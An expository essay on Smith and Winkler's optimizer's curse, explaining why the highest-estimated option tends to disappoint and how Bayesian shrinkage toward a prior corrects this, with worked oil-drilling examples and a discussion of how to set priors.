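# Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, in theory and in practice

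## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the amount by which a chosen option's true value is expected to fall short of its estimate because the option was chosen for having the highest estimate. It can arise wherever people choose among options they value imperfectly, as when an oil company ranks places to drill or a drug firm decides which compound to fund. Even when the estimators are honest and careful and each estimate is right on average, the highest one will tend to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

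James E. Smith and Robert L. Winkler, both at Duke University's business school, named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), published in *Management Science*. They wrote for decision analysts, who build quantitative models to advise companies and governments on large decisions. The paper opens with a scene that a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), quotes at length. A team of analysts recommends an innovative investment with a large positive expected value. The executive who must decide finds nothing unfair in the analysis but is still sceptical. Smith and Winkler thought her scepticism had a sound basis that their own profession did not understand well.

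### What an analysis estimates

A decision analysis assigns each option a number, usually its expected net present value (NPV). A project's NPV is the sum of its future cash flows, discounted to today. The analyst calculates it for each way the project might go, then averages the results, weighting each by its probability. Some analyses instead use expected utility, which also allows for the decision maker's dislike of risk. The analyst then recommends the option with the highest number.

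Suppose a company is considering drilling a well. A dry hole would have an NPV of −$20 million and a strike an NPV of $50 million, and the company's geologists put the chance of a strike at 60%. The expected NPV is then $22 million. Since the well will either lose $20 million or make $50 million, neither outcome would show whether the estimate was right.

Smith and Winkler measure error against a "true value", written μ, which is the expected value that the analysts would find if they had unlimited time, money and computing power. The value estimate, written V, is the figure that a real study produces with limited resources. If unlimited study of the rock would have put the chance of a strike at 50%, the well's true value is $15 million, and the estimate of $22 million is $7 million too high, regardless of the drilling results. In pages reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's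 Curse* (2019), Smith and Winkler suggest that the estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting job, while the true value could cost millions to calculate.

The decision analyst S. N. Tani had already objected to the word "true" in 1978. He pointed out that such a value is subjective, since it depends on what the decision maker knows, and he preferred to speak of "authentic" probabilities. Smith and Winkler note the complaint and keep the word. The complaint is still relevant to testing the theory, because nobody ever observes a true value. A company observes only the realized value, a single draw from a distribution whose average is the true value. Smith and Winkler, following earlier writers, call the realized value minus the estimate the postdecision surprise. For one project this surprise is mostly luck, but over many projects the luck tends to cancel, and the average surprise approaches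 the average of true value minus estimate. The expected disappointment is the average of the reverse difference, estimate minus true value, for the chosen option.

### Bias and noise

An estimate can go wrong through bias or through noise. An analyst who always forgets the cost of dismantling the rig will overvalue every well, and her estimates are biased because she would make the same error if she repeated the study. Another analyst forgets nothing but works from a small sample of rock, which sometimes makes the well look better than it is and sometimes worse. Her estimates are noisy but unbiased, because her errors would average out to zero if she repeated the study many times on fresh samples.

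Smith and Winkler call the second analyst's estimates "conditionally unbiased", meaning that for any given set of true values, the error in each estimate averages zero. In symbols, E[V | μ] = μ for each option, where E is the average over all the errors the study might have made. One cannot reasonably ask more of an honest analyst, but this does not guarantee that she will not disappoint her client.

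Unbiased estimates guarantee zero average disappointment only for an option fixed in advance. If a client asks about the northern well and drills it whatever the estimate, his average disappointment is zero. If he asks about ten wells and drills the one with the highest estimate, the errors affect which well he chooses. Wells with overestimated values are more likely to rank first, so the errors of the wells that rank first don't average zero.

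### Three options worth nothing

The simplest illustration in the 2006 paper has three options, each with a true value of zero. The errors in the three estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

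The figure follows from how choosing the highest estimate reshapes the bell curve. For the highest of three estimates to fall below some level, all three must fall below it. If a single estimate does so with probability F, all three do so with probability F × F × F. A single estimate is negative half the time, but all three are negative only one time in eight, so the chosen option has a positive estimate seven times in eight. Ben-Haim derives the new curve by multiplying the ordinary bell curve at each point by *n* times F to the power *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of options. For three options, this factor is below one up to roughly the 58th percentile, then rises above one and approaches three at the far right. Low and middling values therefore become rarer, high values become more common, and the average rises.

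The effect does not depend on the true values being zero or on the unit. If three projects are each truly worth $10 million, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $4 million, the highest estimate will average about $13.4 million. Because all three projects are worth the same, the decision maker could not have chosen better even with perfect information. But on average she receives $3.4 million less than she expected, which matters a good deal if she has borrowed against that money or turned down a safe alternative worth $12 million.

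More options make it worse, though at a diminishing rate. The 2006 paper gives these averages for options of equal true value, in units of the standard deviation of the errors:

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The second option adds 0.56 and the tenth adds only 0.06. With 30 options the figure is around 2, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The relevant number is how many options someone has evaluated, which may be larger than the number the decision maker sees. If an executive's staff evaluates thirty options and shows her the three with the highest estimates, she faces the disappointment that goes with thirty.

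### When the options really differ

Smith and Winkler say that options of equal value are in a sense the worst case, because the errors alone determine which option has the highest estimate. They also moved the true values apart, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and kept the errors as before. As Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks. If it were always chosen, the choice would in effect be fixed in advance, and the disappointment would be zero.

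The 2006 paper reported the right direction for this result but the wrong numbers. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the mistake. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to their simulation model and published new figures that February in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original figures for the chances of picking the best option were correct.

| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Disappointment as corrected in 2007 |
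|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction changes the practical lesson. Based on the published figures, one could have treated the curse as a minor problem limited to near-ties, because most of it had disappeared at a separation of one standard deviation. In the corrected figures, more than half of it remains at that separation, even though the decision maker picks the best option nearly three times in four. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes, dated December 2019, which reprint the original table without the correction.

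Much of the disappointment remains even when the choice is usually right. Part of it comes from cases where a worse option wins because its estimate happens to be far too high. But the best option's estimate also tends to be too high when it wins, because an estimate that was too low would often have let a rival win.

The table also shows how much a better analysis can reduce the expected disappointment. If the true values of three projects lie $2 million apart and the errors have a standard deviation of $2 million, the separation is 1.0 and the expected disappointment is 0.54 × $2 million, or $1.08 million. Halving the standard deviation raises the separation to 2.0 and cuts the expected disappointment to 0.21 × $1 million, or $0.21 million, about a fifth of what it was.

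### The general result

The examples assume bell curves, equal standard deviations and independent errors. The curse itself needs none of these, and a proof that Ben-Haim sets out takes one line. Call the chosen option *c* and the option with the highest true value *b*. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because *b* has the highest true value, so subtracting μ(b) takes away at least as much as subtracting μ(c). The second holds because *c* has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero over all possible errors in the estimates, because the true values alone determine which option is *b*, so *b* is fixed in advance and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, and its average therefore cannot be negative. It is positive if there is any chance that another option's estimate will beat that of *b*.

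The proof establishes the sign of the expected disappointment but not its magnitude, which depends on the number of options, the size of the errors, the correlation between them and the spread of the true values. Positively correlated errors, such as those of several development plans that all rely on one estimate of the oil in a field, generally make the disappointment smaller.

### The idea before 2006

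People in business had long noticed that projects fall short of their forecasts. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies. 80% of respondents thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated; 37% of them attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Both explanations are about bias, and both may well be true. Selection is a third explanation, and it would leave a company disappointed even if its staff were honest and experienced. A company can't distinguish the three from a record of disappointing projects alone.

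The third explanation goes back at least to a short note by K. C. Brown in the *Journal of Finance* in 1974. As Rasmusen summarizes it, the forecasts for adopted projects will look overoptimistic because firms do not adopt projects with low forecasts. Brown's firm accepts every project that clears a bar, while Smith and Winkler's decision maker takes only the one with the highest estimate, but both selection rules favor projects whose value has been overestimated. Edward Miller later argued from examples that managers should deliberately allow for this bias. In 1984 Harrison and March took up the subject for students of organizations, and Smith and Winkler got the phrase "postdecision surprise" from them. In 1989 Hobbs and Hepenstal, coming from engineering, concluded in *Water Resources Research* that optimization is optimistically biased. These literatures had little to do with one another.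 *The Optimizer's Curse* cites Brown, and Harrison and March, but not Miller, Rasmusen, or Hobbs and Hepenstal.

The optimizer's curse is related to the better-known "winner's curse", which comes from oil auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, described the winner's curse in 1971, and AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* credits them with naming it. When several companies bid for one lease of uncertain value, the highest bidder "tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", as *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes them. The rivals each estimate the value of the same prize, and a sensible bid depends on how many rivals there are and how they are likely to bid. The optimizer's curse can arise without rivals, when one decision maker chooses among several options.

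Smith and Winkler's first new contribution in 2006 was the name, which may have mattered more than one would like. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the blogger's own article with much the same content, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which was published a year after Smith and Winkler's and by his count has had three citations in about twenty years. Smith and Winkler also stated the effect for any choice of the highest estimate, showed that it could be large, and presented it to decision analysts as a flaw in their standard procedure. As a remedy, they proposed using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value before choosing. The remedy was not wholly new, since Rasmusen had written down the formula for the normal case in 1992, for a manager deciding whether to replace a policy of known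 value with a new one.

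## The 2006 prescription and why it works

In the pages of their paper that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler ask analysts to treat value estimates "like the noisy estimates that they are". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the passage that lays out the procedure. As a series of steps, it runs:

1. State a prior for the true values. This is a probability distribution that describes what options of this kind are worth on average (m) and how much they differ (variance τ²).
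2. State how accurate the analysis is, by giving the distribution of the estimate V for any given true value μ. If the estimates are conditionally unbiased, this mostly comes down to the error variance σ².
3. Carry out the analysis, then use Bayes' rule to combine its estimates with the prior. The result is a new distribution for each true value, and the average of that distribution is the option's posterior mean.
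4. Rank the options by their posterior means and choose the highest. That posterior mean, and not the original estimate, is the value to expect from the choice and to put in the budget.

The idea had an engineering precedent. Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, note that in 1989 Hobbs and Hepenstal had already suggested modeling the posterior distributions of project values. Kettunen and Salo credit Smith and Winkler with a formula that removes the curse when the prior and the errors are both normal.

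### The normal case

Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and that the estimate of an option truly worth μ follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to its prior density times the density of the observed estimate:

posterior ∝ exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2σ²].

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain μ gives

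−½ [(1/τ² + 1/σ²) μ² − 2 (m/τ² + V/σ²) μ].

This is the exponent of another bell curve, whose mean is (m/τ² + V/σ²) divided by (1/τ² + 1/σ²). Multiplying top and bottom by τ²σ² gives

posterior mean = (σ²m + τ²V)/(τ² + σ²) = m + α(V − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage weight α lies between zero and one, so the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate. The posterior variance is (1 − α)τ², which is smaller than the prior variance because the decision maker has learned from the analysis.

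Suppose an oil company believes that prospects of a certain type are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $30 million. It then estimates that one prospect is worth $160 million, based on a study whose errors also have a standard deviation of $30 million. Then α = 900/(900 + 900) = 0.5, and the posterior mean is $130 million.

The estimates vary partly because the prospects differ, which contributes τ² to their variance, and partly because the studies contain errors, which contributes σ². So α is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. When an estimate is $60 million above the prior mean, a fraction α of that excess is, on average, real.

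Bayes' rule divides the excess between the real part and the error in proportion to their variances. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* instead divided it in proportion to their standard deviations, reasoning that each part should lie about the same number of standard deviations from its average. If the errors had a standard deviation of $60 million and the true values had one of $30 million, the reader's method would count a third of the excess as real, when the correct share is a fifth.

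### Many options at once

With several options, m becomes a list of prior means, one for each option, and V a list of estimates. The variances become covariance matrices, which are tables that also record how each pair of options varies together. Let T be the covariance matrix of the true values, S that of the errors, and I the identity matrix. In this notation, the formula that Kettunen and Salo give is

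posterior means = m + W(V − m), where W = T(T + S)⁻¹,

and the posterior covariance matrix is (I − W)T. The matrix W does the job of α. If neither the true values nor the errors are correlated, W has the options' separate shrinkage weights along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula treats each option on its own.

When the true values are correlated, the estimate of one option carries information about the others. Kettunen and Salo mention research projects aimed at the same market, whose values all depend on the market's size. If two such projects each have a prior mean of 100 (in millions of dollars), a τ of 30 and a σ of 30, and their true values have a correlation of 0.5, then W has 0.467 on the diagonal and 0.133 off it. Estimates of 160 for the first project and 100 for the second then give posterior means of 128 and 108. The second project gains 8 even though its own estimate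 equals its prior mean, because the high estimate for the first suggests a larger market. Errors shared by the projects would enter through S and also change the weights.

The formula extends to choosing a portfolio of projects. If carrying out one project doesn't alter the value of another, the expected value of a set of projects is the sum of their posterior means. Kettunen and Salo therefore replace the raw estimates with posterior means and look for the affordable set with the highest total. If the distributions aren't normal, there may be no simple formula for the posterior means, and the analyst then has to compute them numerically.

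### Why the expected disappointment is zero

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the 2006 paper, gives a short proof. Write v̂(i) for the posterior mean of option i, which is E[μ(i) | V], and let c be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once the estimates V are known, all the posterior means are known, and so is c. Therefore

E[v̂(c) − μ(c) | V] = v̂(c) − E[μ(c) | V] = v̂(c) − v̂(c) = 0.

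The expected disappointment is zero for every possible set of estimates, so it is also zero on average over all of them.

The same argument fails for raw estimates because their errors average zero only when the true values are held fixed. The choice can then still vary with the errors, whereas holding the estimates fixed also fixes the choice. Smith and Winkler call conditioning on the estimates "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* copied into the comments. When deciding, one knows the estimates but not the true values, so expectations should be conditional on the estimates.

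The proof applies to any rule that chooses on the basis of the estimates, even a poor one, as long as the decision maker uses the posterior mean of the chosen option as her forecast of its value. It does not assume normal distributions or independent errors.

The 2006 paper gives an example, which Ben-Haim reprints, of two options with equal true value. Each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision maker then picks an overestimate. To apply Bayes' rule, let the true values vary too. Suppose each of two projects is worth 90 or 110 with equal chances, and each estimate is 10 too high or 10 too low with equal chances, all independently. An estimate of 80 can only come from a project worth 90, and an estimate of 120 only from one worth 110. An estimate of 100 is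 equally likely to come from either, so the project's posterior mean is 100.

| Higher of the two estimates | Chance | Posterior mean of the chosen project |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/16 | 90 |
| 100 | 8/16 | 100 |
| 120 | 7/16 | 110 |

The higher estimate averages 107.5, but the chosen project is worth 103.75 on average, so anyone who relies on the estimate is disappointed by an average of 3.75. The posterior mean of the chosen project also averages 103.75, so relying on it causes no disappointment on average.

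The formula for correcting estimates of independent options does not include the number of rivals, even though the curse gets worse as options are added. With more rivals, the winning estimate tends to be more extreme, and the formula makes larger corrections to more extreme estimates. In the earlier example, the prospects have a prior mean of $100 million and both standard deviations are $30 million. The highest of three estimates averages about $136 million, and the highest of ten about $165 million. The formula removes half of the excess over the prior mean in each case, leaving $118 million and $133 million, which is what the chosen prospects are truly worth on average. The correction therefore works even if the staff discarded most of the rivals before the executive saw the list.

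Posterior means undervalue exceptionally good projects on average. If a prospect is truly worth $160 million, its estimates will average $160 million over repeated studies, but its posterior means will average only $130 million. However, the company cannot tell this prospect from more ordinary ones whose studies happened to come out at $160 million, and the true values of all prospects with that estimate average $130 million.

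### What the guarantee assumes

The proof uses two expectations, one when the analyst calculates the posterior mean and one when the chosen option's true value is revealed. They cancel only if both use the same distributions, so the prior has to match how true values vary and the stated accuracy has to match the real errors.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates the importance of this with a puzzle. Suppose an analyst claims to know nothing about the options' values and adopts a nearly flat prior. Then τ² is very large, α is almost one, and the posterior means are almost identical to the raw estimates. According to the theorem, the analyst should expect no disappointment, yet choosing the highest raw estimate is what produces the curse.

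The promise holds only if the true values are as widely spread as the prior assumes, in which case errors seldom affect the choice. For options with the same prior and equal, independent normal errors, the expected disappointment from using raw estimates is k × σ²/√(τ² + σ²), where k is the average highest value in n draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three options). With three options and a σ of $30 million, this is about $18 million when τ is $30 million and only $2.5 million when τ is $300 million. An analyst who assumes the wider spread when the narrower one is true will remove almost none of the disappointment. According to the post, people's priors will probably be too wide in general, so some of the curse will remain. The post also points to Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version, which uses the estimates to help locate the prior mean.

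A second study can also correct the forecast, without any prior. The same post describes a case where each option has two unbiased estimates with independent errors. The decision maker uses the first set of estimates to choose an option and the second to predict what that option will deliver. Errors in the second set did not influence the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen option. People who build machine-learning models do something similar when they choose a model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on another.

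This method's weakness is that the choice uses only part of the information. If a company with three of the prospects above splits each study into two equal halves, the error variance of each half is twice that of the whole. The company's forecast is unbiased but noisier, and choosing on half the evidence gets it a prospect worth about $115 million on average, compared with $118 million if it had used all the evidence.

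### When the choice changes

If all the options share one prior and have equal, independent errors, the correction doesn't change their ranking. Every posterior mean is m + α(V − m) with the same m and α, so a higher estimate always gives a higher posterior mean. But the value expected from the best-ranked option falls, or rises if its estimate is below the prior mean, and this can change the company's decision. If a rival offers $140 million in cash for the prospect that the company estimated at $160 million, the company would drill based on the raw estimate but sell based on the posterior mean of $130 million.

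The ranking itself can change when some estimates are more accurate than others. Take two projects from a group with a prior mean of 100 and a τ of 30, again in millions of dollars:

| | Estimate | σ | Shrinkage weight α | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 180 | 60 | 900/4500 = 0.2 | 116 |
| Project B | 150 | 15 | 900/1125 = 0.8 | 140 |

A company that goes by the raw estimates will choose A, expect 180 and get 116 on average. If it chooses B instead, on average it will get 24 more and will not be disappointed. The estimate for A would have to exceed 300 before A ranked above B after the correction. There is still roughly one chance in five that A is truly worth more, because the posterior standard deviations are about 27 for A and 13 for B.

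Shrinkage helps noisy options whose estimates are low. If the estimates had been 40 for A and 60 for B, the posterior means would be 88 and 68, and a company that had to carry out one of the two should pick A, despite its lower estimate. A very noisy study is weak evidence about a project's value, whether its estimate is high or low.

Different priors can also reverse a ranking, even when the errors are equal. Suppose that familiar projects average 100 and novel ones 60, with τ and σ at 30 for both. A familiar project estimated at 130 has a posterior mean of 115, while a novel one estimated at 140 has a posterior mean of only 100. The executive in Smith and Winkler's opening scene, whose analysts recommended an innovative investment, is in a similar position. Whether she should share their enthusiasm depends on what innovative investments have usually been worth, which she can't learn from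 the analysis of this one.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* proposed a game that shows how much depends on the prior. Ten boxes contained gold coins, and each had a number written on it. One box was marked 50, which was exactly right. For the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number of coins. Those nine numbers ranged from 36 to 60. The reader advised taking the box marked 50, then revealed that the other nine each held 45 coins.

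Another reader thought this was a trick, because the rules never said that the noisy boxes held similar amounts, and without that knowledge the box marked 60 was the better bet. A third reader said more precisely that you should take the 60 if you don't know that the boxes are alike, but that if you do know, the expected content of that box is no longer 60. Both have a case, since the rules stated the errors but not the prior. But the numbers on the boxes give some evidence about the prior. Their standard deviation is about 8.5, and the dice alone would produce about 8.2, which leaves little room for real differences between the boxes.

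*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* says that Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address whether the Bayesian procedure leads to better choices or only to more modest estimates, and it argues that the choices do improve. Let c be the option with the highest posterior mean and r the option with the highest raw estimate. For any set of estimates, the expected true value of c minus that of r equals the difference in their posterior means, v̂(c) − v̂(r), which cannot be negative because c has the highest posterior mean. If the two rules ever pick options with different posterior means, the Bayesian rule does better on average. This result also requires the right prior and error model.

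The abstract of *The Optimizer's Curse* says one can view these methods as "disciplined skepticism". An undisciplined sceptic might cut every estimate by 20%. That would turn 180 and 150 into 144 and 120, so she would still choose project A, and she would expect too much from A and too little from B. Bayes' rule sets each cut according to how noisy the estimate is and how far it lies from what such projects are usually worth. Using it also requires the sceptic to write down her doubts, so other people can challenge them.

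### The value that an analysis claims to add

Analysts sometimes justify their fees by the value they have added. According to a summary of *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler define this as the estimated value of the recommended option minus that of the default, which is the current plan or whatever the client would have chosen without an analysis. Companies have taken an interest in this figure, and the paper cites a 2001 study by Clemen and Kwit of the value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak.

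The curse inflates the recommended option's estimated gain over the client's default, usually by a larger proportion than it inflates the option's estimated value. The default was fixed before the analysis, so only the recommended option's estimate is too high on average. The gain is the difference between the two estimates, so it contains the whole bias but is usually a much smaller number.

In the earlier example, where three projects are each truly worth $10 million, the highest estimate averages about $13.4 million. The analysts will therefore claim, on average, to have added $3.4 million, but they have added nothing, because the client would have had a project worth $10 million without their analysis.

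When the projects differ, part of the claimed gain is real. With three of the prospects described earlier, whose prior mean is $100 million and whose standard deviations are both $30 million, the claimed gain averages $36 million and the true gain averages $18 million. In this symmetric case, the real share of the claim is α. An analyst who used posterior means for both the recommended option and the default would claim the right amount on average. She would also never report a loss, because the highest posterior mean cannot be lower than the default's. But her claims would be smaller than those of a competitor who used raw estimates, which may make a consultant hesitate to adopt the method when competitors do not.

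### Are the estimates already Bayesian?

Decision analysts already work with subjective probabilities, so one might expect their estimates to include prior beliefs. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether the post amounted to a warning against treating "unbiased estimators" as posterior means. If a geologist's 60% chance of a strike already reflects how often such wells succeed, the expected NPV calculated from it may already be a posterior mean. If it is, it needs no correction, because choosing the highest of several posterior means brings no expected disappointment.

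The objection is mathematically sound. An estimate V can equal the true value μ on average for any given true value, so that E[V | μ] = μ, or the true value can equal the estimate on average for any given estimate, so that E[μ | V] = V. An estimate that contains any error can't have both properties. If it did, E[Vμ] would equal E[μ²] by the first property and E[V²] by the second. Then E[(V − μ)²], which equals E[V²] − 2E[Vμ] + E[μ²], would be zero, so the estimate would contain no error. Smith and Winkler assume the first property in deriving the curse, while an ideal Bayesian analyst's estimates would have the second.

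A reader of the Columbia blog post *The optimizer's curse* came to the same difficulty from the other direction. He thought the curse seemed to violate the tower property, the rule of probability that the average of conditional averages is the overall average. He worked out that it doesn't, because the analyst has only estimates of the conditional averages, and the errors in those estimates affect the choice. If the analyst knew the true conditional averages, there would be no curse.

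So the disagreement is about what analysts produce in practice. On the LessWrong post, the reply to the first reader was that separate Bayesian estimates would have the same problem, because they would leave out information the options share. Asked whether he meant only that each estimate must be conditional on all the available information, the replier agreed. Suppose a geologist starts from a vague prior and values a single prospect at a posterior mean of $160 million. Given her prior, she has made no mistake. But a company that has drilled a hundred such prospects and found them worth $100 million on average has information her figure leaves out, and it should still shrink her estimate.

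This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it does not show that every estimate needs shrinking.

If the geologist had allowed for the company's record herself, she would have reported $130 million, and an analyst who applied the formula again would arrive at $115 million, which is too low. A company can check which kind of estimate it has by looking at past projects. If projects estimated at $60 million above the average turned out $60 million above it, the estimates were already posterior means. If they turned out only $30 million above it, the estimates were raw and α was about 0.5. The check has to cover projects with a wide range of estimates, and enough of them for luck to average out.

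The first commenter on the post had a different worry, that the adjusted estimates are just new estimates with the same problem. Correct posterior means don't have this problem, because the proof already accounts for choosing the highest of them, so shrinking them again would be a mistake. But when the prior and the error variance are guesses, the posterior means contain errors of their own, and choosing the highest will again tend to favor options whose errors are positive.

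Ben-Haim accepts the theorem but asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and he offers a method that doesn't need them. The decision maker names the lowest value she could accept, then works out how far off each option's estimate could be before its value fell below that level. For a single project, this robustness is the estimate minus the required value, divided by a measure of the likely size of the error. With σ as that measure and a required value of 100, project A scores (180 − 100)/60, or 1.3, and project B scores (150 − 100)/15, or 3.3. Project B is more robust if the required value is below 140, and A is more robust if it is above 140.

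The method therefore penalizes noisy estimates without using a prior, though it still needs a rough idea of their errors. Its recommendation can depend on the required value. It also doesn't give an expected value for the chosen project, so a company that wants to know how much money to count on still needs a prior or a second study.

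## Obtaining the prior and the error variance

The examples so far used given values for the prior mean m, the spread of true values τ and the typical size of the errors σ. A real company has to find these values, and a study of its options doesn't report any of them. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* called the remedy "rather straightforward", which is a fair description of the algebra, but most of the practical work and most of the disagreement are about the inputs.

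### Asking experts

An analyst can set the prior by asking people who know the field. She might ask a geologist for the value that one in ten prospects of this type would fall below, and the value that one in ten would exceed. On a bell curve these points are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so answers of $60 million and $140 million imply a prior mean of $100 million and a τ of about $31 million.

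The geologist's answers have to be about the true values of prospects rather than the outcomes of single wells, which vary much more. She should also answer before she sees the estimate. If an estimate of $160 million has already raised her idea of a typical prospect from $100 million to $130 million, the formula will count the same study twice. With α at 0.5, the posterior mean will be $145 million instead of $130 million.

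Psychologists have repeatedly found that the ranges people give are too narrow. Suppose τ and σ are both $30 million, but the geologist's answers imply a τ of $15 million. The shrinkage weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and the posterior mean of the same prospect drops to $112 million, so the company may sell it for $120 million when it is worth $130 million on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts the opposite mistake, a prior that is too wide because the analyst knows little. Both mistakes happen, and the analyst can't tell from the answers alone which one has occurred.

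Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, preferred to leave his prior informal. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* quotes him as saying that his brain draws on many reference classes at once, and that a prior containing only what he could name and justify might be much less accurate than his gut. Christian Smith, who wrote the essay (no connection with the James Smith of the 2006 paper), finds this odd because a prior needs no justification to go into a formula, and anyone who can draw a distribution can calculate with it. He is right about that, and eliciting a prior is one way of writing down a gut feeling, but nobody else can check a gut feeling until outcomes come in.

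### Borrowing the prior from past projects

Records of comparable projects are easier to check. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out a way to use them in 1979, in "Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures". The forecaster picks a reference class of past cases and finds out how their outcomes were distributed. She makes an intuitive forecast for the new case, judges how well such forecasts usually predict outcomes, and moves hers towards the class average:

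corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive forecast − class average),

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

This has the same form as Smith and Winkler's formula, but its weight ρ is the square root of their α, leaving aside luck in the outcomes. The weights differ because Kahneman and Tversky start from a forecast that gives each prospect the value matching its apparent rank in the class. A prospect that looks like one of the best 2%, for example, gets a value that only the best 2% reach. Such forecasts vary about as much as the true values do, whereas raw estimates vary more because they also contain errors.

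If m is $100 million and τ and σ are both $30 million, a prospect that looks two standard deviations better than average has an intuitive forecast of $160 million. ρ is 0.71, so the corrected forecast is $142 million. A raw estimate in the same relative position would be $185 million, and halving its distance from the mean also gives $142 million. An analyst who applied ρ to the raw estimate would get $160 million, which is too high.

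Dan Lovallo and Kahneman recommended the procedure to executives in 2003, in the *Harvard Business Review* article "Delusions of Success". They described a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' forecasts ranged from 18 to 30 months, but the work took eight years. When someone asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own forecast.

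Lovallo and Kahneman advise choosing a class that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to resemble the project. A novel project may have no such class, and the choice then matters a good deal. In the earlier example of familiar and novel projects, the correction reduces an estimate of $140 million to $120 million or $100 million, depending on which class the analyst chooses.

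A less obvious problem is that luck adds to the spread of the outcomes. Suppose every well in a class has a 50% chance of a strike, with the payoffs used earlier, a loss of $20 million or a gain of $50 million. Every well then has the same true value, $15 million, and τ is zero. But the outcomes have a standard deviation of $35 million, and a company that took this for τ would shrink its estimates far too little. Luck averages out in the class mean, so the analyst can still estimate m from the records. To get τ², the analyst has to subtract the variance due to luck from the variance of the outcomes.

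The records also leave out the options that the company turned down. In the earlier example, prospects averaged $100 million, but the one with the highest of ten estimates was worth $133 million on average. If the company had always drilled the prospect with the highest estimate out of ten, the prospects in its records would average about $133 million. Using that figure as the prior mean would make every posterior mean about $16 million too high.

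Scientific journals have a similar gap. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, Van Zwet and Cator (2020) took more than a million confidence intervals that Barnett and Wren had collected from the medical database Medline and converted them into z-values, each an effect divided by its standard error. Values between −2 and 2, where results usually miss statistical significance, were very scarce. Anyone who took a prior from this record would conclude that small effects are rare. Van Zwet and Cator also gathered 732 z-values from a preliminary step in 51 articles, before the researchers had picked out the significant results, and found that small values were the most common.

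### Learning the prior from the current batch

A company without an archive can use its current estimates to help set the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's hierarchical prior as shrinking each estimate towards a weighted average of a prior mean chosen beforehand and the mean of the current estimates. The Columbia blog post *The optimizer's curse* notes that the blogger's own paper also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

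In the normal case the weights are easy to derive. The analyst treats m as unknown and gives it a bell curve of its own, with mean m₀ and variance ω². Each of the n options has a true value drawn around m with variance τ², and an estimate with error variance σ². The average estimate V̄ then varies around m with variance (τ² + σ²)/n, and Bayes' rule gives

best guess of m = m₀ + w(V̄ − m₀), where w = ω²/(ω² + (τ² + σ²)/n).

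The analyst uses this guess as the prior mean in the usual formula. Suppose m₀ is 100, ω is 20, and τ and σ are both 30, in millions of dollars. If ten estimates average 130, w is 0.69 and the best guess of m is about 121. An estimate of 160 then has a posterior mean of 140, compared with 130 if the analyst had kept the prior mean at 100. If there were only three estimates, also averaging 130, w would be 0.4 and the posterior mean would be 136.

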